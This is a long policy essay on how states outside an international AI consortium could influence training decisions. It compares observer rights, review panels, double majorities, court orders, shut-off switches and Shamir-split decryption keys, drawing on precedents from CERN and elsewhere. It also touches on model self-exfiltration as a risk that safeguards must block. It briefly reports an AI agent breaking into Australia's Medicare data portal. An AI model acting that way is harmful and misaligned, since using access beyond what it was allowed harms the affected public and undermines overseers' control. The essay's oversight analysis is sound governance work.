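Delegates could not judge a training run from the panel's annual report. The consortium would have to show them its safety tests and risk estimates, but giving all 193 governments the full technical details would make theft much more likely. A small group of experts appointed by the Assembly could examine the sensitive evidence and publish its conclusions. Most governments would then rely on those experts' judgement, so the choice of experts might influence the result more than the debate does.

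Approval would come early enough only if the clause applied before training began and again at each danger threshold. A single vote at the start would cover a system whose abilities nobody yet knew. Repeated votes would give outsiders better evidence, but by the later votes members would have spent more money and would have a stronger reason to finish.

If training could not proceed without approval, non-member states would be able to change the result, but it is less certain that they would use that power to encourage caution. In February, China asked the AI panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and the Group of 77 spoke about better public services, education and health. Governments that want those benefits might approve a risky run in exchange for access to the model.

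The treaty would also have to prevent the usual ways of evading such a clause. It could cover the training of military AI and require a member that leaves to give up the consortium's chips and models. The Assembly could not seize these itself, so someone else would need physical control of the equipment or the power to shut it down.

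## Observer seats, advance notice and requests for review

Members that would never let the General Assembly block a training run might still accept weaker rights for outsiders. An observer can attend meetings and speak. A state with a right to notice learns of a plan in advance and can comment on it. A right to review lets people at risk ask independent experts to examine a decision, although the original decision-makers keep the final say. International bodies have offered all three for decades, and opponents have tried to use them against projects they feared.

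### What an observer may do at CERN

CERN, the laboratory whose name the AI proposals borrow, has 25 member states, each with one vote on its governing Council. Another state can become an observer if it contributes enough and two-thirds of all the members agree. According to a CERN (2024) resolution on Japan, the current minimum contribution is 25 million Swiss francs towards an upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider, the laboratory's main machine. Japan had promised equipment worth 23 million francs, so it added 2 million in cash to reach the minimum. Its new observer status will end when the upgraded machine stops running.

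Observers may attend and speak at the Council's open sessions, but they cannot vote. Under CERN's rules (CERN 2023), anyone can attend open sessions, so Japan's money bought the right to speak, along with a place in restricted sessions when the Council discusses the project. Observers need an invitation from the Council's president to enter closed sessions. They cannot propose an amendment or move to postpone a decision, and only the president or five member states can call an extraordinary session.

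Attendees normally get the agenda three weeks before a session and the documents two weeks before. Every document starts out confidential, and the Council decides at the session which ones to release. It may keep a document confidential for political, legal, commercial or security reasons. In an AI consortium, those reasons could apply to nearly everything about a training run.

The Council can also take observer status away. CERN records that it suspended Russia's in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. But observers can become members or associate members. Israel was an observer in 2008 and became a member in 2014, and CERN's *Our Member States* now lists India and Türkiye, also observers in 2008, as associate members.

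The main problem with this model for an AI consortium is that it admits states for helping to build the system, so it would leave out states that could be harmed by it but have nothing to contribute.

### The collider and the end of the world

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in September 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a microscopic black hole that would sink into the Earth and slowly consume it. CERN's members decided whether to run the machine, but everyone else would have shared any danger. Similarly, an AI consortium's members would decide whether to scale up, and non-members would share any risk.

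CERN's management commissioned a safety report on the LHC from a mostly external panel, which found no danger in 2003. It then asked a second group to update the work. Five physicists, four of them from CERN's own Theory Division, wrote the update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). The legal scholar Eric Johnson (2009) notes in *The Black Hole Case* that the review's first version listed the fifth physicist as a member of that division too.

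Their main argument was that collisions like the LHC's had already happened in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, and more than 3 × 10²² of them have had at least the energy of an LHC collision. The collider's two largest detectors would record about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in their planned lifetime.

3 × 10²² / (2 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 150,000

So the Earth had survived the equivalent of more than a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes.

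Ellis and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth. The collider's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there could be slow enough to stay. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five reviewers, and fellow physicist Steven Giddings looked for objects dense enough to trap the fast ones. They identified eight white dwarfs, the compact remnants of dead stars, with the right mass, age and magnetic field. The survival of those stars suggests that dangerous black holes of this kind do not exist.

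The president of the Council then asked CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a group of 20 external scientists, for an independent opinion. A panel of five, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, fully endorsed the review in the committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. On 5 September, five days before the first beam, CERN's director-general called any suggestion of a risk "pure fiction" in a statement (CERN, 2008).

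People from CERN asked the question and accepted the answer at every stage. The United States, Japan, Russia and India had observer status, but CERN's account does not mention them helping to choose the reviewers or the questions.

The reviewers were very probably right. Astronomers anywhere can check the evidence about cosmic rays and white dwarfs without access to CERN or trust in its staff. An AI consortium could not offer outsiders comparable evidence, because superhuman AI systems have no natural equivalent to observe. Outsiders would have to rely much more on evidence the consortium itself produced, so the independence of its reviewers would matter more than it did at CERN.

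Johnson questions that independence. He says that every major paper behind the safety case for the LHC and for an earlier American collider had at least one author with a compromising affiliation. He adds that the reasons for confidence kept changing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that in 1999 physicists ruled out black holes, arguing that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make one. New theories then suggested that the LHC might. The 2003 report relied on the expectation that such black holes would evaporate at once. A leading expert on evaporation later questioned this, and by 2008 the argument rested mainly on stars.

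Johnson calls this last step a retreat. That seems a little unfair, since Ellis and colleagues still expected black holes to evaporate and offered the stars as additional proof. But the physicists of 1999 had also sounded certain, and their reason held up for only a few years.

His best point concerns what experts mean by a significant risk. He reports that a review of the American collider called a 1-in-5,000 chance of destroying the Earth "comfortable". With about six billion people alive at the time, that is 1.2 million expected deaths. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance", a phrase that combines an estimate of the risk, p, with a judgement that p is below the acceptable limit, p*. Physicists are the right people to estimate p, but they have no special claim to set p* and may set it too high if they badly want to see the results of the experiment.

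### What happened in court

Opponents sued in at least three countries. A Swiss court dismissed one case because CERN's treaty with Switzerland gives it immunity, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures by e-mail without giving reasons. In Germany, a woman wanted her government to use its membership of CERN to stop the collider from running at full power. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to hear her complaint because she had not substantiated it. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the judges as saying that she could not give "a coherent account" of the disaster she feared. A later German ruling against CERN's critics relied on reports from 2003 and 2008 that CERN itself had commissioned, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

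The American case shows that observer status can unexpectedly weaken a legal challenge in the observer's own courts. Two residents of Hawaii argued that the US government should have prepared an environmental impact statement before helping to build the Large Hadron Collider. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), a judge of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed their claim 16 days after the collider's first beam. She accepted that the US had given $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no say in CERN's decisions. The appeal judges agreed in 2010 that the case could not proceed. In the text reproduced in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), they call the feared harm speculative and add that the US "enjoys only observer status", so a ruling against it would not affect the collider.

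The American government had paid half a billion dollars and could attend the Council, but its citizens could not hold it responsible for what the Council did, because it had no vote. An observer in an AI consortium could likewise appear to be involved in a decision without being answerable to anyone for it.

Johnson accepts that judges cannot check the physics themselves, but argues that they should still rule, by examining the people and methods behind the assurances. A court could ask whether the theory or calculations might be wrong, and whether the experts had been too trusting or had a stake in the answer. It could also question staff under oath about doubts they had kept to themselves.

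Using Johnson's method, a court could judge how far to trust a safety assessment, but not how dangerous the project was. The LHC's reviewers had conflicts of interest but were probably right, so a judge who followed the method strictly might have stopped a harmless experiment. Johnson cites a more practical idea from the physicist Francesco Calogero, in which one team would assess the risk as objectively as possible while a "red team" tried to prove that the experiment was dangerous. An AI consortium could let non-member states appoint the red team.

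### Advance notice and the Ostrovets plant

The Espoo Convention, a treaty on environmental impact assessment that came into force in 1997, gives states a right to hear about dangerous projects next door. It sets out the following steps:

1. The country planning the project notifies any other party that it may significantly affect, no later than it informs its own public.
2. The neighbour says whether it wants to take part. If it received no notice but thinks it should have, it can ask for information, and a commission of experts can advise on whether serious harm is likely.
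3. The planning country assesses the likely effects and describes reasonable alternatives, including, where appropriate, not going ahead. It must also identify gaps in its knowledge.
4. The public in both countries can comment, and the two governments discuss alternatives and ways to reduce the harm.
5. The planning country takes "due account" of all this, makes its decision and sends the neighbour its reasons.

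These steps must happen before the project is approved, but none of them lets the neighbour veto it. The treaty applies to a list of activities that includes nuclear power stations but not AI training, although parties can agree to cover other activities case by case. The US signed the treaty but never ratified it.

Belarus planned a two-reactor nuclear plant at Ostrovets, about 20 kilometres from Lithuania and 50 from its capital, Vilnius. It notified Lithuania in 2008 and held a hearing in Vilnius in 2010. Lithuania thought Belarus had left important questions unanswered, and in June 2011 it complained to the committee that monitors compliance with the convention. Belarus began building the first reactor in November 2013. In June 2014, the convention's parties endorsed the committee's finding that Belarus had breached several obligations. In February 2019, the parties found Belarus in breach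 again because it had not properly justified choosing Ostrovets over other sites. The first reactor began supplying electricity in November 2020, and the second followed in 2023.

The convention's parties could publish their findings and urge Belarus to comply, but they had no control over the site or the funding. Russia had agreed to lend Belarus up to $10 billion, and a Russian state company built the plant. Lithuania stopped buying electricity from Belarus when the plant started, but by then Belarus had already spent most of the money.

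Lithuania did benefit somewhat from the procedure. It received documents, its citizens could ask questions, and an independent committee confirmed part of its complaint. That confirmation mattered because Lithuania had other reasons to oppose the plant. It had planned a nuclear plant of its own until voters rejected the idea in 2012, and it wanted to depend less on Russian energy. Members of an AI consortium could easily dismiss an outsider's warning as self-interested, but that would be harder if a neutral committee supported it.

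Even a binding judgment may not stop a project when the only proven violation is procedural. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled that Uruguay had broken a treaty by authorising a pulp mill on a shared river without first giving Argentina the required notice. The Court found no proof that the mill had caused unlawful pollution, so it let the mill keep running and held that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy. To prevent this, an AI consortium's charter would need to say in advance that an approval given without proper notice is void.

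### Independent review and the Arun III dam

The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993, after criticism of a dam it had financed in India and pressure from the US Congress, which controlled a large contribution to the Bank's funds. The panel has three members, who cannot work for the Bank afterwards. Two or more people in the borrowing country can complain that the Bank has broken its own policies and that this has harmed them or is likely to. Under the original rules, the Bank's management had 21 days to reply, and the panel then had another 21 to recommend whether to investigate. The Bank's board decides whether to allow the investigation and how to respond to its findings. The panel cannot cancel a loan or award compensation.

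The World Bank Inspection Panel's first case was Arun III, a hydroelectric dam planned for a remote valley in eastern Nepal. The project would have cost about $1 billion, roughly as much as the Nepali government spent in a year. A group of Nepalis complained in October 1994 that the Bank had not properly studied smaller alternatives or the effects on local people and forests. The panel recommended an investigation, and the board approved one limited to the environment, resettlement and indigenous peoples. In June 1995 the panel reported problems with how the Bank had applied its policies. James Wolfensohn, who had just become the Bank's president, ordered a further review, and in August he withdrew the Bank's support because he judged the risks too great for Nepal. The other funders would not proceed without the Bank, so the project ended.

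The complainants in Nepal had no more formal power to stop a project than Lithuania did. But they complained to the dam's prospective funder before it had committed the money, and Nepal could not afford the dam without that money, whereas Lithuania complained to a committee with no influence over the Russian loan.

A later case with the same panel supports the idea that money made the difference. In 1999 the Bank's board approved a loan for a Chinese programme that included moving about 58,000 farmers into an area that Tibetans consider part of their homeland, but agreed to withhold the resettlement money until the panel had investigated. The panel's report was highly critical, and in July 2000 the board rejected management's plan to fix the problems. China then withdrew its request and said it would use its own money.

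There were other differences besides money. Wolfensohn had not championed Arun III, so he could drop it without admitting he had been wrong, and Nepal's government had changed during the dispute. His decision did not stop the dam permanently, since an Indian state company began building a larger version in 2018.

Outsiders rarely have this kind of financial leverage over an AI project, and they can lose it quickly. By the time of the Hawaii lawsuit, the American parts for the collider were already in Geneva, under CERN's complete control. A state that contributes chips or money to a consortium should therefore deliver them in stages and keep the right to withhold the next delivery. States with nothing to contribute would need a sympathetic funder. The consortium could also freeze the budget for a training run during a review, as in the Chinese case.

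### Consultation at the speed of AI

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, counting the hours a skilled person would need. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over t months, the length therefore grows by a factor of

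2^(t/3.6)

| Procedure | Time taken | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an ordinary CERN Council session | 21 days | 1.1 times |
| Inspection Panel, from complaint to recommendation | 42 days | 1.3 times |
| Arun III, from complaint to withdrawal | 9 months | 6 times |
| Ostrovets, from complaint to first endorsed finding | 3 years | 1,000 times |

The last figure assumes the trend will continue for three years, and nobody knows whether it will. METR also measures ability on mostly technical tasks, not danger. But even Arun III, a fairly quick case, took long enough for the best public models to go from tasks of 27 hours to about 160 hours, or four working weeks.

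The value of consulting outsiders depends on whether training stops during the consultation. If training continues, their comments will describe an earlier version of the system. A pause avoids this problem but may let rivals catch up. Members would probably accept a pause of six weeks far more readily than one of nine months. To finish in six weeks, the reviewers would need to be already appointed, with security clearance and an agreed set of tests.

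Much of the consultation could also happen before training begins, since the consortium would know the planned size of a run months ahead. Outsiders could comment then on the proposed safeguards and on which test results should stop the run, leaving only the new results to consider at the danger threshold.

The thresholds would need frequent revision. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) suggests a binding agreement for systems that are trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and also show exceptional capability, with the UN scientific panel reviewing the threshold on a fixed schedule. METR's measure of capability would grow tenfold between annual reviews, so it would be safer to start a review each time measured capability doubled.

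### Learning about an accident months later

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

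A more harmful breach could have done a lot of damage in three months, and the government would not have known to look for it. Australia is a rich country and a close American ally, and Forethought would make it a founding member of the project. A poorer state outside the consortium would probably find it harder to detect a breach or to get answers afterwards.

States faced a similar problem after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Within months, governments had agreed a convention that requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that may affect them. Sweden could detect the accident with its own instruments, but an AI agent that copies a database may leave no sign that the victim would notice. Outsiders therefore depend more on the developer's honesty,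 and a duty to report needs a firm deadline. European data protection law generally gives organisations 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data. A consortium could adopt the same limit, counted from when its staff first suspect an incident, so that a long internal investigation could not delay the warning.

Stauffacher proposes voluntary common formats for incident reports and voluntary shared methods for evaluating models. These would make reports easier to compare, but a voluntary format would not help a government that received no reports.

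### What outsiders could see

A consortium could keep its models' parameters secret and still show outsiders a good deal about the risk.

Evaluation results are the easiest to share. A useful report would include which abilities the testers measured, how the model scored, and how much time and computing power they spent trying to get its best performance. Readers need the last item because a failure to find a dangerous ability means little if the testers barely tried. The consortium could leave out any of the model's answers that would help someone make a weapon. Before the decision, it could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full report. An inspector who later saw the report could use the code to confirm that nobody had changed it, but not that it was truthful in the first place.

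A safety case would explain why the members think continuing is safe, which test scores alone do not. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have long had to write them. For a training run, the members might claim that the model cannot yet copy itself to outside computers, or that the safeguards would stop it if it tried, and they would give evidence for each claim. Outsiders could then dispute a particular step instead of expressing general unease. The members should state the estimate of p and the limit p* separately, so that they could not present a value judgement as a technical conclusion.

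Inspectors with security clearance could examine the most sensitive evidence inside the laboratory and publish a summary stating what they saw, what the consortium refused to show them, and whether the evidence supported the safety case. Petropoulos and colleagues point to new technical tools that might allow outside scrutiny without revealing sensitive data, but say this work is at an early stage.

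The choice of inspectors would matter as much as it did at CERN. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a laboratory in which a board of independent experts would help write the safety framework and also audit whether the laboratory followed it. Those experts might be slow to find fault with rules they had helped write. Non-member states could appoint a separate group to do the audits, which would take very little power from the members.

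### Writing these rights into a charter

The three older systems all restrict who can use them. CERN requires a large contribution, Espoo requires membership of the treaty, and the Inspection Panel requires residence in the borrowing country. None of these conditions would suit a danger that could reach everyone. A consortium could send notice to every state and accept a request for review from any five states, say. The rules would need to name Taiwan explicitly, because other governments might object to calling it a state.

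Requests for review would be less open to abuse than votes, since a government that wanted to delay a rival or bargain for aid would still have to persuade the reviewers. They would also restrain the members less. An outsider with only these rights could change a scaling decision by finding a mistake, embarrassing governments that care about their reputation, or persuading a funder to withdraw. If the members already understood the risk but did not care about foreigners, a better safety report would not change their minds.

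Members could most easily evade the rules by deciding for themselves when the rules apply. Belarus accepted that the Espoo Convention covered its plant, but argued about whether it had done enough to comply. A consortium could avoid even that argument by classifying a training run as too small or too safe to require notice. Espoo offers a partial remedy by letting a neighbour ask a commission of experts whether a project is likely to cause serious harm. A consortium could require a similar body to decide within days whether a run needs notice.

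The Inspection Panel judges whether the Bank has followed its own policies, so it could do little if the Bank had none. Outsiders would gain little from a similar panel if the consortium's safety policy was vague, or if members could weaken it the week before a review. They would need a policy that set clear, fixed conditions for continuing past each danger threshold, and enough notice of any change to object before it took effect.

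## Vetoes, double majorities and shared shut-off powers

A charter could let non-member states halt a dangerous training run without having to persuade the consortium's members, by giving them vetoes, a separate vote, access to a court or control over the equipment. But non-members could also use these powers to stop worthwhile runs, and the countries most able to build AI alone would have the strongest reasons to reject such powers.

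### The cost of a single-state veto

Suppose that 20 states each hold a veto, and that a training run is worthwhile for members and outsiders taken together. Each state still has a 3% chance of blocking it, perhaps because its experts misjudge the risk or its government wants something else. If the states decide independently, the chance that at least one of them blocks the run is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

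With 193 veto-holders, the chance of at least one veto would be 99.7%. Real governments don't decide independently, and the chance would be lower if allies tended to object together. With 20 veto-holders who always voted the same way, it would fall to 3%.

Requiring more than one objection helps a great deal. The table compares the worthwhile run with a dangerous one that each of the 20 states has a 20% chance of opposing.

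| Objections needed | Chance of blocking the worthwhile run | Chance of blocking the dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 99% |
| 2 | 12% | 93% |
| 3 | 2% | 79% |
| 6 | Under 0.01% | 20% |

Requiring two objections instead of one to block a decision prevents about three-quarters of the mistaken blocks and gives up little protection. Requiring six would work only if the evidence of danger was clear enough to convince many more states. These probabilities are invented, but a single-state veto always leaves the result to whichever veto holder is most inclined to object.

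*Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019) reports that each of the 24 board members of the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, had an effective veto. The US had used its veto to block a Chinese bid for a loan, and the board had repeatedly put off several policies. Representatives of vulnerable communities wanted reform so that money would flow faster, while emerging economies resisted it. In July 2019, the board adopted a procedure for voting when consensus failed.

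A state can also use a veto to seek a concession on an unrelated issue. In January 1997 the UN Security Council was ready to send 155 military observers to Guatemala, where a peace agreement had just ended a long civil war. China vetoed the mission because of Guatemala's support for Taiwan. Ten days later, after talks with Guatemala, China dropped its objection and the Council approved the observers unanimously.

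A veto-holder can bargain each time a new decision is needed. In 2014 the UN Security Council authorised UN aid deliveries into Syria through four border crossings without the Syrian government's consent. The authorisation needed regular renewal, and Russia used vetoes and threats of vetoes to get the number of crossings cut to two in January 2020 and one that July. In July 2023 it vetoed a nine-month renewal, even though a General Assembly debate would follow. A consortium would also need a new decision at every danger threshold.

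Even modest demands can add up to more than a project is worth. In the earlier invented example, a run with a 0.5% risk brings the members an average net gain of 9 (10 − 0.005 × 200) and leaves outsiders with an average net loss of 2 (0.005 × 800 − 2). The members could fully compensate the outsiders and keep a gain of 7. But if 20 outside states each held out for 0.5, their demands would total 10, which is more than the members' gain of 9, and the members would do better to abandon the run.

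### Why a separate majority matters

A double majority requires a proposal to win separately in two groups of voters. It gives non-member states a collective veto without giving each state its own.

Suppose outsiders hold 10 of the 100 votes on a consortium's council, and continuing a training run past a danger threshold needs two-thirds. If 70 of the members' 90 votes are in favour, the run continues whatever the outsiders do. Now suppose the charter instead requires two-thirds of the members' votes and a majority of the outsiders' votes. The members' 70 votes still meet their requirement. Outsiders still have only ten votes, but five are now enough to stop the run, however many members support it.

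As with an Assembly veto, self-interested outsiders could make the consortium too strict. In the example, they would block every run with a risk above 0.25%, whereas equal weighting would allow risks of up to 1.2%.

Payments could close that gap. Members could afford to compensate outsiders for the run with a 0.5% risk, but not for one with a 3% risk, from which members would gain 4 on average and outsiders would lose 22. The two sides can agree on a payment only if the risk is below 1.2%, so a collective veto with easy bargaining would produce the same decisions as an outsider weight of 1. A majority rule within the outsiders' group also makes holding out harder, because members can do without the support of a state that asks too much. This assumes that governments demand enough to cover what their people stand to lose, but ministers who would receive the money might settle for less.

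### Donors and recipients in two environmental funds

The Multilateral Fund helps developing countries pay for replacing chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which the 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones. Under UNEP's *Terms of reference for the Executive Committee*, the committee seeks consensus first. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of each group. (UNEP is the UN's environment programme.)

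When all 14 members vote, a two-thirds majority requires ten votes. If all seven developed countries and three developing countries support a proposal, it gets ten votes but still fails, because three of seven is not a majority of the developing countries. Four countries from either group can therefore block a decision. According to UNEP's *Executive Committee*, this prevents either donors or recipients from dominating the fund.

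The committee had apparently never used these voting rules by July 2011. Reed (2011), in *The Multilateral Fund Governance, Business Model, Access and Resulting Overall Achievements*, told the designers of the Green Climate Fund that it had always decided by consensus. It had approved $2.6 billion by then, so the threat of a block had not stopped it from working. Reed also reports that donors had paid over 97% of what they pledged. But donors and recipients had already accepted the goal of eliminating the chemicals, and were mostly deciding how to pay for it. An AI consortium's members and non-member states might disagree about whether to scale up at all.

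The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which funds environmental projects, counts both countries and their financial contributions when it votes. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025) traces the GEF's 1994 restructuring to developing countries' calls for democratic decision-making. Until then, the GEF had used the World Bank's system of weighting votes by capital.

Under the council rules reprinted in GEF (2024), 16 of the 32 seats belong to developing countries, 14 to developed countries and two to central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. The council decides by consensus, but if it cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, any member can demand a formal vote. A proposal then passes only if its supporters make up 60% of all participating countries and have made 60% of all contributions.

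The GEF had 182 participants in 2011, so 73 of them could have blocked a proposal even if they had contributed nothing. So could donors who had given just over 40% of the money. Both majorities are calculated from the full membership, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Multilateral Fund doesn't count abstentions. An AI consortium that wanted doubtful or absent states to slow it down would do better to copy the GEF's rule.

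The GEF council doesn't seem to have voted either. Pérez del Castillo (2009) interviewed 31 of its 32 members for *Governance of the GEF* and found that it had never voted. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Global Environment Facility Fund (GEF)* describes all the council's decisions as made by consensus, meaning that no member objects.

Consensus can hide a lot of pressure. Marcoux, Peeters and Tierney (2011), in *Principles or Principals*, recount how the GEF's council came "to the brink" of a vote over a plan to steer grants towards countries with better governance. Most recipients and some donors opposed the plan. The recipients had enough votes to block it, but they gave way when the US, the UK and France threatened to withhold contributions. In a later funding round, the GEF's secretariat proposed $785 million for land degradation, a priority for many poor countries. Donors settled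 on $400 million, which the council approved.

Developing countries had also hoped that their new votes would shift money away from the World Bank, which donors preferred, and towards UN agencies. Marcoux and colleagues found that the Bank alone handled 39.1% of project money in 1991–95 and 38.9% in 1996–2008. That comparison comes from an early draft and cannot show what would have happened without the double majority. Staff drop projects that they expect a coalition to reject, so recipients may have prevented some projects without a vote. Still, the formal veto gave them much less control than one would expect from the rules.

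Recipients could not use their veto to make donors pay, so blocking a plan could leave them with less money. Non-member states that only wanted to stop an AI consortium's training run would be in a stronger position, because a veto would stop it. Their position would weaken if members could retaliate by cutting off their access to existing models. A charter with a double majority should therefore guarantee that access however a state votes.

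### The Seabed Authority and the state that stayed out

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Its 36-member council includes four major consumers of the minerals, four of the largest investors in seabed mining, and four countries that export the minerals from mines on land. Another six seats go to developing countries with special interests. The Authority's assembly of all members elects the whole council and fills the remaining 18 seats mainly by region.

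Each four-member group forms its own voting chamber, and the developing countries in the remaining seats form a fourth. When consensus fails, most substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority, and a majority of any chamber can block them. Three of the four exporters can therefore block such a decision, which gives a collective veto to countries whose export prices could fall if seabed mining added to the supply of minerals. The council can adopt mining rules only by consensus, so a single member can block them.

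The rule for approving an individual mining contract has almost the opposite effect. Once a technical commission recommends a contract, the council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. Two of the four investors can therefore save a contract that the other 34 members want to reject. If the council takes no decision, the contract is normally approved automatically after 60 days. A consortium that copied the chambers without checking this default could let the companies that wanted to train a model veto a decision to stop it.

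The US never joined the Authority, although a 1994 agreement reserved it a seat in the consumers' chamber. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for seabed mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. Five days later, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine in the Pacific. In January 2026 the US regulator finalised rules that let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together.

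None of the Authority's chambers could vote on the American application, and the US had never promised to obey them. The Authority had some influence over the company, whose other subsidiaries held exploration contracts with the Authority, but none over the US government's power to issue licences. If a state with its own frontier developers stayed outside an AI consortium in the same way, the non-member states' separate majority would apply only to that state's competitors.

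### Stop orders from a court

On 9 May 1973, Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. Fallout from earlier tests had reached both countries. On 22 June the Court voted 8 to 6 for an interim order that France should avoid tests depositing fallout on either country's territory.

The Court required only that the evidence not rule out irreparable damage, rather than proof that the tests had caused serious harm. That standard is promising for AI, where outsiders might have only a few worrying test results. The Court also acted within about six weeks, far faster than it usually gives a final judgment or an advisory opinion.

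But France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, refused to appear and resumed atmospheric testing in July. It carried out another series in 1974, the year President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and his ministers publicly announced that France would move its tests underground. In December the Court held that these statements legally bound France, so it no longer needed to decide whether atmospheric testing was lawful.

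France kept its promise. The order may have contributed, but so may protests in the Pacific and French progress with underground testing, and their effects are hard to separate. France then tested underground in Polynesia until 1996. When New Zealand tried to reopen the case in 1995, the Court refused because the original dispute had concerned atmospheric tests. An order that described an AI training run just as narrowly might not cover the same work done by another method.

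The Court ruled in 2001 that its interim orders are legally binding, which had been uncertain in 1973, but it still cannot enforce them. A consortium's treaty could improve on this by requiring members to accept a court's jurisdiction in advance, with no exception for national defence, and to suspend training as soon as an outside state filed a credible case. The treaty could also have the court's orders go directly to whoever controlled the power supply or the decryption keys, so that training could be halted even if the laboratory refused to comply.

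### Shut-off switches and divided keys

Forethought proposes an international AGI project in which the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to shut-off switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's parameters and divide them among the founders. Decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of those countries. These measures would guard against an American attempt to take full control after the project had created AGI.

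Engineers could divide the decryption key with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. They would choose a random curve

f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

and give each of the nine founders a different point on it. (The arithmetic uses whole numbers within a fixed range.) Any six points are enough to work out the whole curve and recover the key, but five reveal nothing about it. Four founders who refused to cooperate could therefore keep the model locked.

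A divided key protects a stored model better than one in training. During training, chips constantly read and change the model's parameters, so whoever controls the machines might be able to copy the parameters. The consortium could lock the model again at each danger threshold, but it would need inspectors or secure hardware to check that nobody had kept a copy.

Shut-off switches can stop a run that is under way, provided the host country cannot disconnect them. Half of the computing power in Forethought's plan would be on American territory, where the US might try to disconnect the switches. The other founders would physically control the rest. Forethought does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, and each of the nine countries had an independent 3% chance of stopping a worthwhile run, they would stop about 24% of such runs.

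A proposal posted to an online forum in 2026 would give every participating state a share of the power to halt dangerous work. An international body would concentrate most advanced chips in a few sites, and a minority of the states, perhaps 30%, could shut them down remotely. In extreme cases, states with missiles could also attack a site, so the sites would be far from cities. A state would have to join to share the shut-off power, but it would not need its own frontier laboratory.

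A switch that can only turn machines off does not help a non-member state steal a model, but every additional holder is another target for hackers or bribery. A false shutdown would do little damage if it only interrupted training, but the damage could be severe if hospitals or air defences relied on the same machines. Non-members' switches should therefore cover training clusters, not deployed systems.

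Simply adding outsiders to the list of key-holders could make theft easier, because thieves would have more places to look for the six points they need. A safer arrangement would use two keys, one divided among the founders and the other among non-members, with both needed to unlock the model. Thieves would then have to steal enough points from both groups. But if too many points in either group were lost or destroyed, nobody could use the model, even for safety research.

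The great powers would compare such a consortium with what they could achieve alone. Suppose a worthwhile run inside the consortium is worth 9 to the US, while a national project would be worth 6 because the US would bear all the costs and face more competition. If 20 outside states each had their own switch, the 46% chance of a block would reduce the average value of the consortium's run to about 4.9, and the US would do better alone. If three states had to act together to block a run, the value would fall only to 8.8.

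Governments also care about sovereignty, and many would refuse any foreign-controlled shut-off switch on their territory. Forethought lists ways other countries could press the US to join an international project, such as withholding chip-making equipment or closing their markets to American AI products. They could use the same pressure to demand a shared switch. Most non-member states have little to withhold, so they would need allies among the countries in the chip supply chain.

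### Powers to delay, or to block only dangerous runs

A right to delay would be easier for members to accept. The British House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills from the elected House of Commons for about a year but cannot block them permanently. The GEF's rules also delay formal votes, normally until the meeting after the one at which members receive the written motion. The GEF schedules regular council meetings about six months apart.

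Suppose the members want to continue a run with a 3% risk, and outsiders can suspend it for 60 days. If the engineers use that time to install safeguards that reduce the risk to 1%, the run will be acceptable even if the members give outsiders equal weight. If the risk stays at 3%, the members can still go ahead when the suspension ends. A charter could require them to first answer an independent safety report and approve the run again by a larger majority.

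At METR's doubling time, the length of task that the best AI models can complete would grow by almost half in sixty days. A rival outside the consortium might catch up during a suspension of that length, and outsiders could use repeated suspensions to demand payment. Allowing one suspension at each danger threshold, and a second only if independent testers found new evidence of danger, would limit both problems.

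One option is to give outside states a binding veto, but only over training runs past an agreed threshold. Suppose the consortium plans ten worthwhile runs, and each of 20 outside states has an independent 3% chance of objecting to any given run. If every state can veto every run, the chance that all ten go ahead is only 0.2%. If just two of the runs cross the threshold and need consent, the chance that both go ahead is 30%. If blocking a run takes three objections, that chance rises to 96%.

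The narrower veto depends on setting the threshold well. If it is too high, outsiders will have no power over the first dangerous runs. Members and outsiders would probably find it easiest to agree on a threshold before they know which laboratory or country will reach it first. Independent testers should decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and a charter could treat a model as having crossed it if testing is refused.

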